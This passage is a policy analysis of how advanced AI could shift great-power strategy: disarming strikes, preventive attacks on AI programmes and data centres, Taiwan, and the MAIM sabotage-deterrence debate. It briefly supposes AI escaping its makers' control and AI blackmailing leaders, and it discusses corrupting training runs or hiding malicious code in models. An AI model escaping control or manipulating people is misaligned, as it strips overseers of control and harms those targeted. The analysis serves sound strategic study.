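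In Pimpale's example of missile defence, costs would have to fall even further. An interceptor costs $10 million, and the missile it must stop costs $1 million. A tenfold reduction would make the two equal, but Pimpale says defence would make sense at $100,000 per interceptor, which is a hundredfold reduction. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting, the defender also needs six of them for a 99 per cent chance of stopping one missile.

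Timing is an even bigger difficulty. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need another two to five years before it could carry out the strike. A rival eight months behind would have the leader's present AI long before then, and could use it to make its own missiles and decoys cheaper. Pimpale acknowledges that a smaller lead makes the task harder, but argues that the leader would keep improving its designs faster than the rival could adapt.

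A disarming strike on China therefore looks implausible unless the American lead grows from months to years. Russia may be more vulnerable. Pimpale treats it as a potential target because it has no significant AI industry and would probably depend on foreign models that are several years out of date.

### Hacking, persuasion and unknown weapons

An attacker might be able to use a cyberattack to stop retaliation without destroying any missiles. Fearon takes this threat seriously, but thinks that strict air-gapping, encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect the systems that launch nuclear weapons. Communications would also be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He adds that widespread hacking might discourage war slightly, since neither side could be sure that its own weapons would work.

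A cyberattack on power stations and banks would be easier, but it would leave the victim with its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war can beat a stronger opponent. The leader in AI might well get its way over territory that mattered little to its rival, but it would have much more trouble getting the rival to surrender.

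The threat from AI persuasion is harder to answer. Fearon imagines an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders or the people who control its nuclear weapons, and admits that he is "not sure what could be done in that case". He doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five most serious problems in such a world. That may be true, but he thereby concedes that a lead in AI could be decisive, because a state would not need to disarm its rivals if it could control their leaders.

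Hendrycks and colleagues also warn of weapons nobody has yet imagined. They recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard sketched the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Fearon objects that if AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy can be shown to work. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make unknown weapons less likely. A better reason for doubt is that turning Szilard's idea into a bomb took 12 years and an enormous industrial effort. Superintelligence might shorten that period greatly, but somebody would still have to build and test the weapon.

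A government would also have to trust the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview, former White House official Nikita Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI's report that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have good reason to hesitate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that no state would hold the advantage if the leading state lost control of its AI.

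### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state might instead become so rich that its rivals no longer mattered. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries began to grow much faster than the rest.

If two economies both grow by 3 per cent a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same proportion. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if AGI and robots let countries turn output directly into more labour. The additional labour would produce more output, and growth would keep accelerating. In its simplest model, a country's output after t years is

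Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Larger economies grow faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and grows at 4 per cent, while another starts with 1 and grows at 2 per cent. After 20 years the larger country is six times the size of the smaller, and after 24 years it is 26 times the size. At 25 years the formula gives it infinite output, so the model must break down before then.

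Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all other countries traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

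Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling abroad. But if an AI taught a German factory to build advanced robots, for example, Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them. For the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, its government would have to block many such profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

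Growth may also be much slower than in this model. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. A RAND simulation suggests that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If a country kept up such an advantage over its rival for 20 years, its economy would roughly double in size relative to the rival's. That would be a historic change, but it would not make a nuclear-armed rival helpless.

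Wealth alone would not overcome nuclear deterrence, since even a country as poor as North Korea can deter much richer ones. But a country with nearly all the world's output could afford the satellites and interceptors Pimpale describes many times over, and its rivals could not afford to keep up. An economic lead is therefore most dangerous as a way to pay for a military one. Unless growth became extraordinarily fast, other countries would see the lead growing and have time to react.

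### Gains that fall short of decisive power

AI could make a first strike more effective without making it safe for the attacker. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would remain, enough to devastate the attacker's country. But if the attacker could also intercept 80 per cent of the missiles carrying them, only about six would get through. A combination of improvements can therefore frighten a defender even if each seems harmless by itself, and the defender can't be sure what losses its enemy would accept.

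Fearon thinks a premeditated attack would still be unlikely, because few leaders would expect to gain enough from it. Two Cold War cases give this some support. Pimpale notes in a longer study that the United States might have been able to disarm the Soviet Union for a brief period in the 1950s. In 1983, a secret American study found that, under generous assumptions, new missiles might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The United States did not attack in either case. Fearon worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

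The target of such an attack would have less reason to be calm. Patell and Guest cite a forthcoming study in which Coates considers an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage unlikely, but they warn that fear of one could still lead foreign governments to attack. Even governments that rejected war might build more nuclear weapons or prepare to launch them at the first warning of an attack. Pimpale expects pressure to do both well before any state finishes the satellites and interceptors. Launching on warning would leave leaders only minutes to recognise a false alarm.

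## Why a state that is falling behind might attack first

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail. One reason is the commitment problem, which arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot make a binding promise about how it will use its future strength.

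If China believed that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it might prefer to fight while it still had a chance. Both countries would be better off if the United States promised not to exploit its advantage and kept that promise. The United States might mean it, but China would have no way to punish a later president who broke it. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do before it had superintelligence that would bind it afterwards.

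Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces this kind of war to large, rapid shifts in power. If a state is about to lose a great deal, its rival may be unable to offer enough now to compensate for the loss.

### When an attack pays

A simple model shows how large the shift has to be. Two states dispute something worth 1, such as control of a region, and one of them expects to become weaker. A share d of the value comes after the shift, and 1 − d comes before it. A war today would settle the dispute for good. The declining state would win with probability p and suffer losses worth c, so war is worth p − c to it.

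If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can do is to give up the whole prize until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After the shift, the declining state's chance of winning a war falls to q. Its rival then needs to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is q − c, or nothing if that is below zero. The declining state therefore attacks if

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(q − c, 0)

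where "max" means the larger of the two values in brackets. The examples below set p at 0.5 and d at 0.9:

| Chance of winning after the shift (q) | Cost of war (c) | War now | Best possible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Peace |

A large expected shift can lead the declining state to attack. In the top row, it attacks even if its rival offers it the entire prize until the shift. When war costs 0.1, the declining state does better by attacking if q will fall below about 0.43. A slow decline of the same total size can be peaceful, because the rival can make a small concession at each step.

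The declining state also has less reason to attack if the shift is further away. If d were only 0.5, it could enjoy half the total value before the shift and would not attack even if q fell to 0.1.

The threat of nuclear retaliation deters an attack by raising c, the losses from war. With a q of 0.1, attacking is no longer worthwhile once c reaches 0.4. A state could easily lose more in a nuclear war than the whole prize is worth, and then no shift in power would make the war worth starting.

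The model probably exaggerates the danger between nuclear powers in another way, because in it the rising state can dictate terms after the shift. A declining state that could still destroy its rival's cities would get better terms. How much it has to fear therefore depends on whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts.

### What an attack on an AI programme would involve

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies the theory of preventive war to AGI. According to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 430* (2025), it looks at four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. The model above takes the last variable for granted, since the rising state always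 exploits its new strength.

An attack on an AI programme need not be a war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists possible targets that include chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build or finance them. Delaney ranks China's options by severity:

1. cyberattacks on data centres and on the training of new models
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables
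3. frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. tactical nuclear strikes on the same targets
6. nuclear explosions high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across the country

The milder options are less likely to work but also much less risky. Suppose a government expects to lose something it values at 100 if its rival's programme succeeds, and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Ignoring other downsides, a missile strike with a 50 per cent chance of stopping the programme is worth 50, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of causing a nuclear war is below 5 per cent. A cyberattack with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 5, so that risk must be below 0.5 per cent. Governments regularly carry out cyberattacks on one another without starting wars, so the second condition is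 much easier to meet. Mueller makes the same point, arguing that when an attack has almost no downside, a minuscule chance of success is little reason not to try.

A state may also hope to attack without being identified. The United States would know who had bombed its data centres, but it might mistake a corrupted training run for an accident, or blame the wrong country. Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a government unaware of its own weakness when it enters a crisis. However, the attacks that are easiest to hide tend to do the least damage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that known cyber operations have mostly failed to achieve strategic effects, largely because they require scarce experts. AI could ease that shortage.

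Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a state that is falling behind. If China damaged American AI and the United States damaged Chinese AI in return, a China that was losing the race might be happy with the exchange, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something worse, and China might not believe that the United States would start a larger war over a damaged data centre.

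Katzke and Futerman also see a limited attack as possible. All-out nuclear war would threaten China's survival as much as an American superintelligence would, but Chinese leaders might judge that they could destroy enough computing power to remove the American lead without provoking such a war. They might be wrong, and believing that a strike would stay limited makes an attack more likely.

Spreading computing over many protected sites would make an attack less effective. Clark says that Burdette and Demelash recommend this if AGI turns out to depend on enormous data centres. Spreading out would be expensive, and Mueller expects private companies to resist the loss of efficiency unless someone convinces them of the need. An attacker can also target any weak point that remains.

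### Why beliefs matter more than AI's real power

As Mueller argues, what leaders expect of AI matters more here than what it can really do, and they need not be confident that the shift will come to attack. Suppose the declining state in the model is unsure whether it will. If the shift comes, q falls to 0.1. If it doesn't, the balance stays even, and the rival must keep offering as much as the declining state could get by fighting. The state attacks if it puts the chance of the shift above 17 per cent when war costs 0.1, or above 44 per cent when war costs 0.3. A government that put the chance of a decisive American lead at 24 per cent, as in the earlier example of Aschenbrenner's four steps, would attack at the lower cost of war but not at the higher.

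Beliefs about the size of the loss matter just as much. If the government weighing a missile strike thought that losing the AI race would be as bad as nuclear war, it would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of nuclear war, instead of 5 per cent.

A little evidence suggests that such beliefs affect what officials would do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on crisis exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Real officials may be more cautious, since they would have to live with the consequences. But bypassing those procedures could also remove a chance for someone to object.

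RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about the size and timing of a danger might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks. The model leaves out this second effect because it treats a 20 per cent chance as a known figure. Real leaders can wait for better information, and waiting is attractive unless they think they are about to lose their chance to attack.

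Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do for its military. The US government can hardly follow this advice on its own, since AI companies attract investment by predicting dramatic results. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei's hope that democracies could use AI to achieve an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Such statements are public, so Beijing can easily find them. Clark sees a dilemma, because officials who understand how powerful AI may become are better prepared for it but also more likely to consider an attack.

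### The leader may attack too

A declining state expects to be weaker later, though it may be the stronger state today. A country that had AGI to itself would be in this position if its rival was about to catch up. Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start one to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

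There are good reasons to expect that a state with AGI would be more likely to attack first than a state without it. The state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, so doubts about AGI's power no longer hold it back, and AGI might also make its attacks more effective. Its rival would have to attack a stronger enemy based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

American analysts have started to discuss such attacks openly. In August 2026, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, by the former White House official Jacob Stokes, recommended that Washington run a simulation to work out when and how it might act to keep China from reaching AGI. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes as suggesting that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Stokes also discusses missiles and bombs, as a last resort with the greatest risk of escalation. The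 TechRadar headline misleadingly makes bombing sound like his recommendation.

Chinese state media read it in much the same way. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* called the report "highly inflammatory", pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, and warned that such ideas could become official policy. Analysts have to think through dangerous options so that governments can avoid them, but a rival that reads the analysis may become more convinced that conflict is inevitable, and that belief is one of the four variables.

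### How earlier preventive attacks turned out

Governments have considered or carried out preventive attacks on nuclear programmes since the 1940s.

| Target | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–54 | Some American officers and officials argued for attacking before the Soviet arsenal grew | Presidents Truman and Eisenhower rejected preventive war |
| China, 1963–64 | The Kennedy administration sounded out Moscow about stopping the Chinese bomb | Moscow showed no interest, the Johnson administration decided not to attack alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
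| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad | Iraq began a larger, secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 uranium centrifuges | Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed scientists, and the United States then bombed three sites | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar during a 12-day war, and the sites suffered heavy damage |

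In all these cases the state that attacked, or considered attacking, was the stronger one, which fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet programme. A monopoly that is about to end may give a state a motive for war without being enough to cause one.

Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a better parallel for a desperate state that is falling behind. Mueller cites it as a case of a government starting a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race could plausibly feel the same way. However, Japan did not have to consider nuclear retaliation, which weakens the parallel.

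None of the attackers in the table struck a country that already had nuclear weapons. The targets also usually recovered, although Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. If preventive attacks mostly cause delays, they seem a poor way to stop AI, but a delay may matter more in an AI race than it did for Israel in 1981. The United States is probably four to nine months ahead of China, so delaying it by six months could remove most of its lead.

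### Attacks on data centres

No government is known to have attacked a data centre to keep a rival from reaching AGI, but Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres in 2026 during wars that had other causes.

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was also damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the sites were supporting enemy intelligence, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare*. In October Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. Mint's *Decoded* reports that these sites housed three supercomputers with Nvidia chips, which Russia will find hard to replace. Ukraine later hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building.

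These attacks are good evidence that data centres are easy to damage. The buildings are large and cannot move, and an attacker can disable one by hitting its power supply or cooling equipment. In the Gulf, water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told The News International that such attacks will probably become frequent.

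They also show the limits of attacking hardware. Mint reports that six months later, Amazon still could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had restored their services elsewhere from copies. A company that kept copies of its best model in several places would likewise keep the model after an attack, but it would lose the computing power to run it and to train the next one.

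Russia did not use its nuclear weapons in response to Ukrainian drone strikes, but this should not reassure anyone considering a strike in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting a full-scale war since 2022, so further drone strikes changed little, whereas an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a war.

### Reasons to doubt that China would attack

Chinese leaders may not believe in superintelligence, or may come to believe in it too late to attack first. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to it. Stokes finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could effectively use an AGI built by a private company.

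Delaney thinks China would have both a reason and an opportunity to attack mainly if the United States took months or years to gain a decisive lead. If an American breakthrough came faster, China might not notice until it was too late, and if progress were slower, the United States might never gain such a lead. Even over months or years, China would see a long series of slightly better models, with no obvious moment to act.

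Fear of nuclear war is a stronger reason for restraint. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another. Even a conventional strike by intercontinental missile could be mistaken for a nuclear attack, because the two look the same until the warhead lands. But leaders have sometimes accepted large nuclear risks to prevent a shift in power. In 1962 President Kennedy blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles, and reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. He chose the blockade over an air strike, however, which supports the view that governments try milder options first.

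China may also prefer to let the Americans build AGI first and then make better use of it. Mueller points out that an attack would then be counterproductive, since it would damage research China hoped to exploit. Even if China had enough chips, this strategy would fail if the American lead grew much faster than China could copy. A sudden breakthrough might also convince sceptical Chinese leaders at the same moment, leaving fear of nuclear war as the main deterrent to an attack.

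Delaney estimates about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it does expect this, it will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. Together these estimates imply a 42 per cent chance of such an attack. Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but much of the difference is that Delaney also counts cyberattacks and sabotage. Still, 42 per cent looks high for a delay that long, given how little Stuxnet achieved.

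Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of such sabotage as a standing deterrent. A one-off attack by a frightened government is different because it may come without warning, giving the other side no chance to back down.

### Taiwan

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would let China slow American AI without attacking the United States directly. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's, so either action would interrupt the supply to American AI companies. China claims Taiwan as its territory and could present the action as part of a dispute that began long before AI. However, the United States supplies Taiwan with weapons and might fight to defend it.

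Cutting off Taiwan's chips would slow American AI gradually. If American computing power would otherwise have tripled in a year, a year without new chips would leave the United States with a third of what it had expected, but no less than it started with. TSMC's new factories in Arizona will also make the United States less dependent on Taiwan over time. China would gain little from cutting off chips if it feared an American breakthrough within months, but much more if it feared a lead building up over several years.

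China probably could not win the race by taking over TSMC's factories and using them. The factories depend on machines, spare parts and chemicals from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and they might not survive the fighting.

American export controls may have weakened one of China's reasons not to attack TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Chinese companies once had access to TSMC's best chips, and the more completely Washington cuts them off, the less they would lose if production stopped. Selling Nvidia's H200 to China has the opposite effect, since TSMC makes that chip too. China would lose much else in a war over Taiwan, including a great deal of its foreign trade, so chips alone are unlikely to decide whether it attacks.

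AI could also affect when China might invade Taiwan. If Chinese leaders expected AI to make the island easier to defend, they would have a reason to invade before that happened. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in a land war, and the same would probably be true against troops crossing a strait. AI could therefore make the next few years more dangerous for Taiwan even if it made the island safer in the long run. If Chinese leaders expected AI to help their own forces more, they would have a reason to wait.

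A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could spread to AI targets even if AI had not caused it. Mueller warns that either country might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions, and Delaney thinks that strikes on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting had begun. Both countries would already face many of the consequences that deter an attack in peacetime, so they would have much less to lose by hitting a data centre.

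## Deterrence by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

A government can also threaten to attack a rival's AI programme in the hope that the threat will be enough. This is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025.

They present MAIM both as a description of the world and as a proposal. They argue that no great power would do nothing while a rival built an AI that could overwhelm it, and that large AI projects are easy to damage, so the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that MAIM would "become the default regime". They also propose that governments spell out the threat and keep their own projects vulnerable to it. Delaney notes that some of the debate has confused the description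 with the proposal, though a person could expect sabotage and still think it a terrible idea.

### From threat to restraint

The threat comes in steps, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an escalation ladder. A state starts by spying on its rival's project. It might then secretly corrupt the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and later fire missiles at data centres. The top of the ladder includes attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting with milder measures gives the rival time to reconsider and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

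If the threat works, it does so roughly like this:

1. A leading state considers a dash for superintelligence, perhaps in secret.
2. It expects its rivals to notice and to wreck the project before it succeeds.
3. It concludes that the dash would cost a great deal and gain nothing, so it holds back.
4. Its rivals face the same threat, so both sides have a reason to negotiate limits and let each other check them.

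*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that even without any actual sabotage, governments might police their own companies simply to avoid provoking one another.

To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that governments tell each other which projects they would find intolerable, and learn to distinguish those from data centres that merely run chatbots for consumers. Governments should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and should not fortify them heavily. Inspections could later supplement spying.

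### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off that rests on second-strike capability. The established nuclear powers let one another own thousands of warheads and would retaliate only if somebody used them. But a state practising MAIM threatens to attack a rival for building the technology, before the rival achieves a breakthrough.

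Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM lacks most of them:

| | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | Gradual progress with no obvious threshold |
| Warning | The victim can see missiles coming | Rivals may miss a project or misjudge its abilities |
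| Culprit | Usually clear | AI could imitate another country's hackers |
| Ability to respond after a first strike | Very likely to survive | Unclear |
| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | Developers may rebuild or move elsewhere |
| Control of the technology | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI might escape its makers |
| Shared understanding | Strong | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong standard. A saboteur who acts before a breakthrough doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. The victim also doesn't need to know who wrecked its project, because the prospect of losing it is a deterrent whoever is responsible. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of MAIM than of nuclear deterrence, since it has to last only for some years,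 until states can move to something easier to verify.

They are right about retaliation but only partly right about the culprit. A state can ruin a training run anonymously, but if it wants the sabotage to warn its rival that worse will follow unless the rival stops, the rival has to know who did it. The comparison with Iran is also less reassuring than it sounds, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

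### Seeing the project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that the United States and China would struggle to see enough of each other's progress. Spies and satellites can track chips, computing power and data centres, but better algorithms may matter as much and are harder to track. American officials of both parties said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1, which needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress might also come in a burst that ends before analysts have understood it. There are also many places to watch, including at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone.

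A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what is needed to build it, so the rival has a strong reason to keep spies out. The rival may also spread false information to seem further behind than it is.

A government with poor information can overlook a real dash or attack a harmless project. The second error is hard to avoid if real dashes are rare. Suppose that five of every 100 projects a government watches are real dashes. Its analysts recognise 90 per cent of those, but they also raise the alarm over 10 per cent of the harmless projects. Of about 14 alarms, only four or five will be justified. A government that acted on every alarm would hit about twice as many harmless projects as dangerous ones. It could wait for stronger evidence, but then it would miss more real dashes or spot them too late.

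Arnold fears that this uncertainty could push each side to strike first. If China thinks the United States is about to attack its laboratories, it may attack American ones first. The case for striking first is weaker than in a nuclear standoff, because wrecking a rival's data centres does not destroy its missiles or stop its hackers, so China would gain little protection. That could change if the rival's best hackers were AI systems running in those data centres.

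Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute that risk to the development of superintelligence, not to MAIM. A frightened government could misread its rival under any policy. But a government that has publicly promised to act on what it sees is less free to wait for better evidence.

Proponents of this kind of deterrence hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that this is circular. A state needs inspections to know whether its rival's AI project has advanced far enough to warrant sabotage, but it can get them only by threatening a rival whose project has already advanced that far. To avoid this problem, it would have to threaten things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to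 AI. Governments tend to resist that sort of blackmail, and any inspections they accepted under threat would need careful checking.

China can currently monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. Security at American laboratories is lax, and Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow their work closely. American agents find Chinese companies harder to penetrate, although many of those companies publish their models. This imbalance helps MAIM while the United States leads, because rivals most need to see the leader's projects. But American companies have good reasons to improve their security, and each improvement would leave China less sure of what they were doing.

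### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research. They cite projections that getting from there to superintelligence would take months to years, which would leave rivals time to respond.

Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw the line, and notes that others expect recursion to move much faster. The speed matters because if a government needs three months to notice the research, agree on what it means and prepare an attack, it would have plenty of time if recursion takes a year but would be too late if it takes six weeks.

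It may also be impossible to say when a state has crossed the line. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing" problem, since a state can approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify an attack. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the recent speed-up to AI, though no single step marked the change. Governments also can't easily single out the dangerous research, because an AI that gets better at programming for customers also gets better at building AI.

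Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a line can be vague and still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Delaney adds that Russia is probably more careful because it doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down.

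In these examples, a state can easily stay well clear of the line, since nobody needs to attack a power grid. But AI companies move closer to the vague line as part of their normal work, every time they release a better model. To stay well clear of it, they would have to give up much of that work, and their government would have to want them to.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line earlier, around things that are easier to monitor, such as factories for advanced chips or large concentrations of computing power. This would delay some of the benefits of AI, and the line would become less useful over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips would keep improving until developers could surpass today's best models without a large data centre. They conclude that deterrence could slow AI for a while but not halt it permanently.

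### Can sabotage stop an AI project?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable at almost every point. Data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that their owners cannot easily put them underground. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Drone attacks in the Gulf and in Russia in 2026 support their view that data centres are easy to damage.

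Damaging a project is easier than stopping it, however. Abecassis notes that developers monitor training closely and can go back to an earlier saved version of the model if they find signs of tampering. Even Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. An AI company under a similar attack could switch off the power before the damage spread, and other sites with different equipment might escape altogether.

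Delaney suggests that China could instead hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders who could not rule out the claim might hesitate to trust the model with weapons or military planning. This could deprive the United States of much of its military advantage without damaging any chips.

War games also suggest that sabotage delays AI projects without stopping them. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret while both continued to develop AI. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development. The sample is small, and the results partly reflect the game designers' beliefs about AI.

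A delay might still be useful. If mutual sabotage cut both countries' pace by a third, a race that would have lasted two years would last three. But the leader would remain ahead, and both countries might spend the extra year defending themselves and harming each other, and do little safety research.

### Is the threat severe enough?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raise a more basic objection. A state that stops its project because it fears sabotage loses the project, just as it would if its rivals sabotaged it, so it may as well carry on and hope they don't succeed.

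A little algebra shows when this objection holds. Let V be what a state gains from a successful dash, and s the chance that sabotage stops it. L is what sabotage costs the state beyond the loss of the project, such as wasted money or damage to other parts of its economy. B is what it gains by holding back, for example because its rival then holds back too. The dash is worthwhile if

(1 − s)V − sL > B

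The threat therefore deters the state only if s is at least (V − B)/(V + L). Some invented values show what this requires:

| Gain from success (V) | Extra loss from sabotage (L) | Reward for restraint (B) | Chance of stopping the dash needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 55% |

The top row is the RAND researchers' case, in which only certain failure would deter the state. Its rivals can make deterrence easier by threatening to do more harm, as in the third row. Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an act unlikely to succeed, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens the actor with harm even if the act succeeds. Abecassis thinks that sabotage of AI projects is too unreliable for denial, so MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

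The bargain in the bottom row achieves almost as much without extra punishment. If a state gains something it values by holding back, a fairly unreliable threat may be enough to deter it. Delaney thinks such a bargain is plausible, because a China frightened enough to attack American AI would probably also agree to limit its own. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, the United States would have strong reason to continue.

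Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to stop a determined state. Protecting its projects would take money and time, which would slow the state down. Rivals could reserve the most severe sabotage for the most dangerous methods, especially recursion, to push it towards safer ones. If it fortified its laboratories and refused to talk, its rivals would at least know what it intended. But if MAIM only slows the leading state and reveals its intentions, rivals must still decide whether to go to war.

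### Would anyone believe it?

A threat of sabotage is convincing only if the state making it would accept the consequences. The United States could threaten to answer sabotage with something worse. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expected that, it would treat China's threat of sabotage as a bluff.

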